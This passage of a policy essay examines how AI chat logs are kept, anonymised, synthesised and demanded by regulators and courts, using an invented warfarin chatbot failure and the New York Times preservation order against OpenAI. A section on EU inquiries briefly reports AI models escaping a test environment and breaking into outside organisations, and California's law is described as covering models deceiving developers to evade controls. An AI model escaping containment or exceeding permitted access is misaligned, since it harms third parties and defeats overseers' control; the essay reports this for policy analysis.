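| What GPT-2 learned from | Accuracy at ε = 4 | Accuracy at ε = 1 (stronger privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| Real chats, with noise added during training | 47.95% | 47.06% |
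| Synthetic chats from DP-RFT | 45.42% | 45.03% |
| Synthetic chats from Aug-PE, an earlier method | 43.61% | 43.46% |
| Synthetic chats written without any private scores | 33.00% | 33.00% |

Training on real chats without noise gave 51.00%. The synthetic chats therefore captured much of what is typical of real ones, even under strong privacy protection. But the score measures resemblance to ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show whether the synthetic chats preserve the unusual ones a safety engineer is looking for.

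Differential privacy works against that aim, because a guarantee that hides whether one person's chat was in the data also has to hide a failure that happened only in that chat. Suppose a synthetic dataset would have a 0.1% chance of containing a recognisable version of the warfarin failure if the daughter had never written to the pharmacy. At ε = 1, including her chat can raise that chance to at most about 0.27% (e × 0.1%), apart from a tiny extra probability that these methods allow. At ε = 4, the limit is about 5.5%.

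Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026) go further and deliberately avoid rare texts in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*. In their experiments, which included user queries from the LMSYS Chat collection, they counted a text as rare if fewer than 100 others were close to it in meaning. If the warfarin chat were rare, their method would almost certainly produce nothing like it. If it were close to thousands of ordinary questions about blood thinners, the method would average them and probably still lose the mistake. Such synthetic datasets are better suited to failures that affect many customers in much the same way.

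### How much synthetic text reveals about its sources

Without differential privacy, synthetic text can reveal whose records went into it. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B on film reviews and, separately, on news articles. They planted test passages in the training data, each repeated 12 times, and had the model generate synthetic text. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text then tried to tell which passages had been in the training data.

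The attack's score is how often it ranks a passage that was in the data above one that was not, so guessing scores 0.5. With passages that resembled the rest of the data, the attack scored 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news. An attacker with access to the model scored 0.91 for the reviews and 0.99 for the news. Keeping the model private and releasing only its text therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

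The model memorised strange wording more strongly but seldom repeated it, and the accuracy of attacks on the synthetic text fell towards chance as the wording became stranger. Even when passages had more natural openings, little of their exact phrasing survived. In one test with 50-word passages, the synthetic text contained on average 4.9 of a passage's four-word sequences if the model had trained on that passage, and 4.1 if it had not. That is reassuring for privacy, but an odd phrase that triggered a failure would probably disappear too.

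Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, built a stronger attack. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, in which they had planted 3,000 passages, each repeated ten times. They then had the model write 100,000 synthetic emails and trained a second model on those. Using the second model, they could identify the planted passages far better than the earlier attack could. Given the first 50 tokens of a planted passage, the second model could sometimes produce the next ten exactly or almost exactly.

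The main experiments used no differential privacy, and a customer's chat would not normally appear ten times in the training data. The results still show that a company should test its synthetic data with privacy attacks before release, as it would test a redacted chat.

### When is a synthetic record outside the GDPR?

A synthetic record is outside the GDPR only if it is anonymous, and calling it synthetic doesn't make it anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, set three tests: whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something specific about a real person. Data that pass all three count as anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis. The chance of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. Consultation on the draft ran until 30 October, according to Inside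 Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

The rewritten warfarin chat would often not be anonymous, because it still follows one family's story message by message. As long as the pharmacy holds the original, it can also match the two, so the rewritten chat remains personal data for the pharmacy and for the AI company as its processor. A new chat about an invented patient who missed a dose of a blood thinner is much more likely to be anonymous, because that situation fits thousands of people.

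When nobody can trace how an inference from a generated dataset arose, the EDPB suggests that the company generate the data twice, once with the mother's record and once without it. If someone can infer her illness only from the first version, the data relate to her. This check also needs the original. Once the company has deleted it, the company can only argue that the inference could have come from general knowledge, and others may rebut that argument.

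Making the synthetic version is a use of personal data, even if the result is anonymous, so it needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception like any other use of the chat. The draft presumes that the earlier basis and exception carry over if the anonymisation belongs to the same activity and serves the same purposes. Anonymising a chat to test the same chatbot for the same mistake could qualify. Generating a dataset from all the pharmacy's chats needs a broader justification than rewriting one chat. Making a synthetic copy also doesn't extend how long the pharmacy may keep the original.

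### What an outsider has to take on trust

An outsider who receives only the synthetic chats has to trust the pharmacy's choice of features. The pharmacy could have published the 12-message version in good faith, with its 0.8% failure rate, and outsiders would have underestimated the original rate by a factor of 15. A less honest company could add a confusing question to make the mistake look like the customer's fault.

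The draft guidelines tell controllers to document how they anonymised data and tested the result, and to keep the records. They cover privacy, not whether the copy fails like the original. The pharmacy could add the failure rates of every version, the exact model and settings, and the causes it considered and rejected. An independent evaluator could watch the comparison before the chat is deleted and sign the results. That would be much stronger evidence than the pharmacy's word. Even then, the synthetic chats would show only that the chatbot could recommend a double dose, not that it recommended one to the daughter.

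## When can regulators and courts obtain the records?

Regulators and courts can demand a company's records, whereas an evaluator such as METR sees them by invitation. In 2025, a court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it was about to delete. But regulators and courts can obtain only records that still exist when the demand arrives, and the laws that make AI companies report incidents rarely require them to include the conversation itself.

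### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

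The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *Article 73*, on the European Commission's site, sets an outer limit of 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* lists shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that notices an incident must tell the provider "immediately", which the Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). The authority can order measures such as a recall within seven days of receiving the report.

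The provider must also investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the warfarin case, the engineers might change how the software trims long chats to see whether the mistake disappears. If they did this on the live system without keeping a copy of the old version, nobody could replay the failure on the original set-up. They could avoid this by experimenting on a copy.

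This rule protects the system but not the chat logs. Suppose Article 73 covered the pharmacy's chatbot and the pharmacy heard about the bleeding 20 days after the chat. The pharmacy would have until day 35 to report it, but the AI company would normally delete its copy of the chat on day 30, and Article 73 wouldn't prevent that. Article 21 lets an authority demand a high-risk system's automatic logs if the provider controls them, but those logs don't have to contain every prompt and reply.

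None of this is much use yet, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

### What the Commission can demand from model developers

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply. Article 55 requires their developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, "without undue delay". The code of practice that Anthropic and OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

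Serious harm to a person's health counts as a reportable incident, so the AI company might have to report the warfarin case even though the pharmacy would not. But the duty would start only when the company learned that its model had probably played a part, and it would most likely need the pharmacy to tell it that.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to help. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

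These two powers complement each other after a failure. With access to the old model version, the Commission's experts could replay the daughter's forty messages if someone had kept them. Without the messages, they could only ask the model their own questions about warfarin, much as the doctors in the bromism case had to do with ChatGPT.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first use of these powers concerns two failures in testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other case, Anthropic's Claude models broke into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

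Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests to leading developers covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models.

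By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

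The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest for failures inside the laboratory. The records of such failures are mostly the company's own test transcripts, which raise far fewer privacy problems than customers' chats.

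Official requests can also arrive months after an incident is disclosed. In these inquiries, both companies disclosed the incidents in July, and the Commission sent its requests in October. Test transcripts can last that long, but an ordinary API log set to delete after 30 days would already have been deleted.

### How the GDPR fits

A company needs a legal basis to send personal data to a regulator. Article 6 of the GDPR provides one if the disclosure is necessary to comply with a legal obligation under EU or national law, but this basis covers only the data that the obligation requires. For example, an incident report can usually explain that a relative asked about a blood thinner after a missed dose without naming the relative or the patient.

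Health data also need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, most likely the one for processing that serves a substantial public interest and is based on a law with suitable safeguards. The AI Act explicitly permits using such data to correct bias but has no similar clause for incident reports. A cautious company would therefore leave out medical details until an authority explained why it needed them, which would be easy to do in the warfarin case.

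Authorities also face limits. Under the GDPR's preamble, their requests should be written, reasoned and occasional, and should not cover an entire filing system. Article 78 of the AI Act lets them request only data that are strictly necessary. They must keep the data secure, protect trade secrets, and delete the data once they no longer need them. An authority could therefore ask for the warfarin chat, and perhaps for similar chats, but not for the pharmacy's whole archive in case it contained something relevant. The duty to delete data would also make an authority a poor place to store records of old failures for future research.

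The AI company's role as a processor would not block a valid request. The GDPR lets a processor depart from its customer's instructions if EU or national law requires it to, though it must normally tell the customer first. Data protection authorities have their own power to obtain any personal data they need for their work. They would mainly investigate whether the pharmacy handled the chat lawfully, rather than why the chatbot recommended two tablets.

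All these powers work only if the AI company has kept the records. If the company lawfully deleted the chat on day 30, it could truthfully respond to a request on day 40 that it no longer has it.

### California and New York

The two main American state laws cover only extreme cases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its amended definitions closely follow California's, but its reporting deadline is much shorter.

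| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical triggers | Death, serious harm to health, infrastructure failure | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after weight theft or loss of control; some deception of the developer | Much as in California |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
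| User records in the report? | Not expressly required | No full chat required, but the inputs behind the failure must be described | No, a short plain description | No, a short plain description |
| In force? | In practice from December 2027 | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One patient's internal bleeding falls far below that threshold. An injury can also count if a developer loses control of a model, but a chatbot that gives a bad answer to an ordinary question is not out of control in that sense. The breaches during testing that interest the Commission might not qualify either, because nobody reported a death or injury.

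The deception trigger applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Finding such a case would probably require detailed logs, but neither state requires developers to keep users' chats for this purpose. California also exempts the reports from its public records law. Outsiders will have to rely on anonymised yearly summaries, which start in 2027.

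New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts only once the developer knows enough to recognise an incident. A short deadline helps the government learn of known incidents sooner, but it doesn't help with failures that nobody has noticed.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A private lawsuit led to much broader preservation than any of these laws. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces the articles for users. OpenAI called such reproduction "a rare bug". The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's logs to find out how rare it is, so the copyright case also became a dispute about outsiders checking a deployment failure.

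In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve all the chats. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected to keeping everything and mentioned privacy laws "throughout the country and the world". In May, the publishers tried again, suggesting in a letter that the volume of deleted chats was significant. OpenAI had still not told the court whether it would set those chats aside voluntarily.

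Wang's *Order* (2025), issued the next day, 13 May, required OpenAI, until further notice, to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. It applied even if a user had asked for deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it.

OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider a day later. It argued that the order made it disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments. For example, it said it could no longer honour a user's request to delete a chat about a relative's health or immigration status. Wang's *Order* (2025) denied OpenAI's request on 16 May but left the company free to renew it. At a hearing on 27 May, she said the order was "not forever" and that the chats would not become public (Bloomberg, *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case*, 2025).

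On 3 June, OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. It made three main arguments:

- The extra chats would serve no useful purpose, because OpenAI already kept tens of billions of others, and the publishers had no evidence that people deleted chats to hide how they had read articles for free.
- The burden was out of proportion. Full compliance would take a great deal of engineering work and damage users' trust.
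- The order rested on a false accusation that OpenAI had deleted chats in response to events in the lawsuit.

OpenAI added that the theory about hiding evidence made no sense for its API because customers could not select individual logs to delete. Wang kept the API in the order anyway. On 26 June, Stein upheld the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

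### Did the deleted chats matter?

OpenAI was right that the publishers did not need more chats just to make their sample bigger. It pointed out that, by the publishers' own account, at least 99.994% of the chats would be irrelevant to their claims. If the remaining 0.006% were all relevant, a sample of 20 million would contain about 1,200 relevant chats, enough to estimate their share of all chats to within about 6% of its value, with 95% confidence. A sample of 120 million would reduce that margin to about 2%.

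But a larger sample cannot correct for a difference between the chats that survive and those that users delete. Suppose users delete 10% of all chats, and the deleted ones are three times as likely to contain a copied article. If the rate among the surviving chats is 0.006%, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.006% + 0.1 × 0.018% = 0.0072%.

Even a perfect count of the surviving chats would then understate the true rate by a sixth. The publishers had no evidence of such a difference between deleted and surviving chats, and OpenAI had no evidence against it. The sensible way to find out is to compare samples of both groups, as the court asked the parties to do. That requires keeping only some of the deleted chats for a while.

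Safety researchers face the same problem. Someone who has misused a chatbot has a good reason to delete the conversation, as does someone who regrets telling it about a suicidal thought. A company that studies only the conversations its users kept could underestimate both kinds of failure.

### Where was the GDPR?

Commentators quickly noticed the conflict with European law. LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve?* (2025) pointed out on 28 May that the order covered data due for deletion under privacy obligations. OpenAI's letter and its June brief refer generally to privacy laws or regulatory commitments without naming the GDPR. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) asked whether the order violated the GDPR but left the question open. It said that the company was complying because it "must follow the law" and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards.

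An American court order is not a legal obligation in the GDPR's sense, because it does not come from EU law or the law of an EU member state. OpenAI could have argued that it had a legitimate interest in obeying the court, and it could have refused erasure requests because the data were needed for legal claims. That argument is reasonable for chats that contain copied articles, but much weaker for millions of Europeans' conversations that have nothing to do with newspapers. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to hand over data is not enforceable in itself unless an international agreement supports it, though other grounds for a transfer may exist.

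No court had to decide this because the parties reached an agreement. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new chats as of 26 September 2025. It also ended the duty to keep segregated chats that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The only exception, wherever the chats came from, was for accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had identified. The geographical limit suggests that European law influenced the settlement, but the document gives no reason for it. By then, the preservation order had overridden Europeans' deletion requests for 136 days.

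OpenAI still holds other chats from April to September 2025. It says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open them, and only to meet legal obligations.

### Twenty million chats, then 88 million more

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had never deleted. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion chats. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted 20 million as a first step after OpenAI cited the cost of a larger sample. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details and hand over all 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had failed to explain how the handover endangered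 users' privacy, given the court's existing confidentiality order. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats.

In December, OpenAI (2025) objected again and reported that Wang had ordered it to give the same chats to the authors suing it in a class action. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, and MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought it sufficient that the chats had been reduced from tens of billions to 20 million, had identifying details removed, and were covered by the confidentiality order. He also gave weight to users having submitted their chats to OpenAI voluntarily.

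The American reasoning in the last point is far from European law. Under the GDPR, giving data to a company for one purpose does not weaken a person's rights when somebody wants the data for another. The American reasoning also does not fit people like the mother in the warfarin case, who never submitted any data.

The publishers and OpenAI then argued over redaction, as the publishers describe in a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI's software had made over 19 billion redactions in the sample it delivered in December. At a hearing in January, Wang mentioned a figure of 15.4 million logs, which would mean an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log. She called the data "unusable". OpenAI had described its redactions as "intentionally robust", and supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering evidence ended. The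 publishers say that this version still hid some of their own names and web domains, which they needed for their searches.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, created before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). She put off a decision on an earlier request for sanctions. Whitford and Rubenfeld (*OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026) describe these chats as recently discovered and anonymous, and say the parties still had to discuss privacy protections.

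According to the July motion, they may have come from two collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, that OpenAI had assembled for an internal project called Giraffe. The project studied how often ChatGPT reproduced its training text. By June 2023, OpenAI had removed identifying details from the larger collection. The publishers allege that for two years OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs for their articles, even though it had tools for doing so.

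They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace more than a million chats in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the originals, and had to replace another 731,402 after a processing error. They also object that it compressed tens of billions of chats in a way that made them unsearchable. Many of the passages supporting these claims are blacked out. OpenAI denies having destroyed data because of the lawsuit and says it complied with the order to produce the sample.

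The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to tell the jury that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, say the motion escalates the dispute. In early November, the parties were still waiting to learn whether the judge would decide the main claims without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

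### Could anyone order the same for safety?

A court could suspend OpenAI's deletion of user data for one copyright lawsuit, but it seems that nobody can do so to learn from dangerous failures. The court's order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. It also could not recover data OpenAI had already erased, and it ended after four and a half months.

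The preserved chats also did not help anyone study safety, because OpenAI could use them only to meet legal obligations. Suppose the daughter had asked about the warfarin in June 2025, through a chatbot that used OpenAI's ordinary API. OpenAI would have kept her chat well past the usual 30 days because of a dispute about newspaper articles, but its engineers could not have opened the preserved copy to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong dose.

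Courts also hear safety cases, and families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's replies to people who later killed themselves. In the United States, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, even without a court order. If a family could show that deleted chats would reveal a pattern of similar replies, a judge could order broader preservation on much the same reasoning Wang used in the publishers' case. The family would need a lawyer, a legal claim and a judge who agreed. Wang first refused the publishers' request, then granted it four months later.

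Some regulators can order preservation too. In January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, after Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, which lets it impose this duty on very large platforms. This is the closest existing equivalent for safety, but it is meant for checking whether a platform followed the law, and it does not suspend deletion for the users of every chatbot. In criminal investigations, EU rules that took effect in August 2026 let judges and prosecutors order specific data preserved for 60 days, with possible extensions.

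The AI Act contains no express power to suspend the deletion of users' chats. The Commission can demand information, and it can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, which might conceivably include keeping certain logs, but nobody has tested that reading. No authority has a clear power to suspend deletion across AI services just so that people can learn from failures.

An order to preserve everybody's chats would probably fail the GDPR's necessity test. A narrower power could work like the rule against altering the system. Once a provider learned of a serious incident, it would have to pause deletion for the affected account and for chats that closely match the failure, until the authority decided what it needed. In the warfarin case, this would have saved the AI company's copy if the pharmacy had passed on the complaint by day 29.

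Any such power would also have to counter companies' incentive to keep fewer records of failures, which the New York case has strengthened. OpenAI built the Giraffe collection to measure a failure of its own product, and its opponents now want to use the collection as evidence. For customers with zero data retention, the court had nothing to preserve. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to study fewer failures, or to delete the underlying chats as soon as a study ends. US courts can punish a party for destroying evidence relevant to a foreseeable lawsuit, but not for never keeping records it had no duty to keep.

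## Do privacy and safety oversight trade off?

A power to pause data deletion after a serious incident would give investigators more evidence but some users less privacy. How much privacy users lose for that evidence depends on what else is held fixed. The question is whether a company with the same technology and budget becomes less able to find and correct failures when it gives its users more privacy.

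### A trade-off that money can shrink

For the hypothetical chatbot with 100,000 chats a day, a 180-day deletion timer saved 180 more failure records a year than a 30-day one, but the company had to hold another 15 million chats. That is a trade-off if nothing else can change. But the company could pay for a better complaints line. Suppose this cuts the average delay before a failure is discovered from 45 days to 15.

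| Average delay before discovery | Records saved per year, 30-day timer | Records saved per year, 180-day timer | Gain from the longer timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 178 of 365 | 358 of 365 | 180 |
| 15 days | 316 of 365 | 365 of 365 | 49 |

With the 30-day timer, the better complaints line saves 138 more records without storing any extra chats. The trade-off remains, but storing the extra 15 million chats now saves only 49 more records.

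A missing record therefore doesn't prove that privacy law required its deletion. If the daughter asked the pharmacy to erase the warfarin chat and no exception applied, the law did require it. If the law allowed the pharmacy to keep chats for 120 days but its lawyer chose 30 because old chats can be used as evidence in lawsuits, the pharmacy had an incentive to delete, which legislators could reduce by changing liability rules. If everyone wanted to keep the chat but nobody had built a way to exempt a single record from the deletion timer, the pharmacy had not invested enough. Preventing the deletion would have required a change in privacy law only in the first case.

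### Where the two conflict

Sidhu and colleagues concede that minimising data can make an incident harder to trace. They add that companies may not know in advance which measurements will matter for judging how severe a harm was. Companies may also not know which data they will need to find the cause. In the invented tests of the warfarin chat, the mistake depended on the length of the conversation, so a company that logged only the last ten messages to minimise its data would have lost that evidence.

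The GDPR lets a company keep the data it needs to investigate failures, but this works less well for failures nobody has imagined than for those the company can describe in advance, because the ICO does not accept storage "just in case". The company could much more easily justify keeping a random 1% of its chats for 180 days, but that sample would include only about four of the year's 365 failures.

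Late discovery makes the conflict between privacy and safety worse. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's software found a user's conversations about gun violence, and staff who reviewed them saw no credible and imminent plan. OpenAI suspended the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and can now contact the police even if the user has not stated a target, a method or a time.

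To find out whether the new threshold is better, OpenAI would need records on the other people it flagged as well as the killer's chats. Suppose a company suspends 1,000 accounts a year for violent talk, and two of the owners later attack someone. Under a looser rule, the company might refer 100 of the 1,000 to the police, including both attackers and 98 people who would never have hurt anyone. It can learn this only if it keeps all 1,000 records for many months and finds out what those people did later. Anonymous copies would be useless because nobody could match them to later events. The company could reduce the intrusion by keeping only its reviewers' notes and having an independent body do the matching, but somebody would still have to hold identifiable records about 998 people who did nothing violent.

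### Stored chats are a hazard too

The opposite argument is that stored conversations can do harm. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files belonging to 302.ai in cloud storage that anyone could open, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). 302.ai is an intermediary that gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, replies, model names and timestamps, much of what an engineer needs to replay a failure. Some also contained birth dates and home addresses. Several came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, which put the manufacturer in much the same position as the Belgian pharmacy. 302.ai took the files offline after the researchers contacted it, and the researchers found no sign that criminals had downloaded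 anything.

Longer retention makes such a leak worse. A single leak could expose six times as many chats if they are kept for 180 days instead of 30.

A company can also pass on its chats lawfully. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went bankrupt in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). That policy had told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Along with the chats, the buyer would get the risk scores that Character.AI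 had assigned to flagged users, which show who had seemed to be at risk.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court ordered an independent ombudsman to review any sale of user data. On 2 December, the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million from the bidder the states had objected to. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denied that this was a sale to a data buyer, arguing that the new owner would run the service and users would keep their chat histories. It also excluded the accounts of under-18s. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called bankruptcy in general "kind of a 'get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge' situation" in EPIC's *AI Weekly*.

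These cases are weaker evidence against keeping safety records than they first appear. Character.AI needed its chat histories to run the service, and nothing suggests that 302.ai stored chats mainly to study failures. Deleting the copies kept for safety would have left most of the exposed or sold text in place. Better security would also reduce the risk of leaks without destroying evidence.

But security measures do not prevent a lawful sale of the data. Under the GDPR, the new owner would become a controller and would have to answer erasure requests, whatever the sale contract said. American users depend much more on the promises of the original company, which may no longer exist. Deletion can also hurt the same users, because the minors' chats may be the best evidence of how the characters harmed children. Character.AI did not explain in its announcement what will happen to those chats.

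### Do people hold back when they expect to be watched?

If users expect someone to read their chats, they may leave things out, which would make the incident record less useful. Most of the evidence for this comes from government surveillance, as Cheon and colleagues acknowledge. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, people viewed fewer privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles and made fewer searches they thought might interest the authorities. Research on health care, which is closer to the chatbot case, has found that fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians.

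Studies of chatbot users suggest a weaker effect. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy.

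A survey of chatbot users leaves out people who avoid chatbots out of distrust. Those who keep using chatbots may also change what they type. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), researchers added a privacy panel to a chatbot, and seven participants said the study had made them more cautious. One had started "removing or faking such data" where possible.

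Faked details could do more damage than missing ones. If Pieter had protected his four-year-old son's privacy by telling the chatbot that the boy was 14, even a perfectly working chatbot would have suggested far too much paracetamol, and the answer would have looked correct in the log.

Letting people edit the record afterwards may work better. *Disclose with Care* (2026) tested this with 188 people interviewed by a chatbot on a sensitive topic. When participants could revise their transcripts with an AI's help, they revealed fewer identifying details without lowering the quality of the data. The pharmacy could offer something similar to customers who report a bad answer, but it would have to warn them not to change ages or doses.

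The chilling argument is therefore plausible but unproven for ordinary users. It is probably strongest for people who think whoever reads what they write could have them arrested or committed to a hospital.

### Contextual integrity and referrals to the police

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory of contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is acceptable when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Much of the dispute so far instead treats privacy as an amount of secrecy, which every extra reader reduces. In Nissenbaum's theory, each flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as confidentiality or consent. If any of these changes, the new flow needs its own justification.

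When the daughter asks about the warfarin, she sends her mother's medical details to the pharmacy to get help. An investigator who reads the chat to find out why the advice was dangerous is a new recipient with a new purpose, but still serves the aim of giving patients safe advice. An insurer who reads it to set the mother's premium does not serve that aim. On this view, the pharmacy can let the investigator read the chat without letting the insurer read it, and a careful investigation need not violate anyone's privacy.

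The survey by Tran and colleagues counts against this view. Each participant judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Asking for consent, anonymising the chats and removing identifying details all made the sharing more acceptable. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, even though the purposes ranged from personalised advertising to studying the risks of AI to society. This may be because users dislike all sharing with outsiders, and the survey did not cover investigations inside the company. Still, a company shouldn't assume that users will accept a new use of their chats just because the company says the purpose is safety.

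Cheon and colleagues apply contextual integrity to companies that report users to the police without a government request. They follow a conversation through five stages and argue that each needs its own justification: the chat, automated detection, staff review, referral to the police, and later use in an investigation or trial. They accept detection and review used to prevent abuse if companies disclose the scope and standards, but want strict conditions for referral.

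In September 2026, for example, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats. The purpose of using her messages had changed from preventing an attack to punishing her for writing them.

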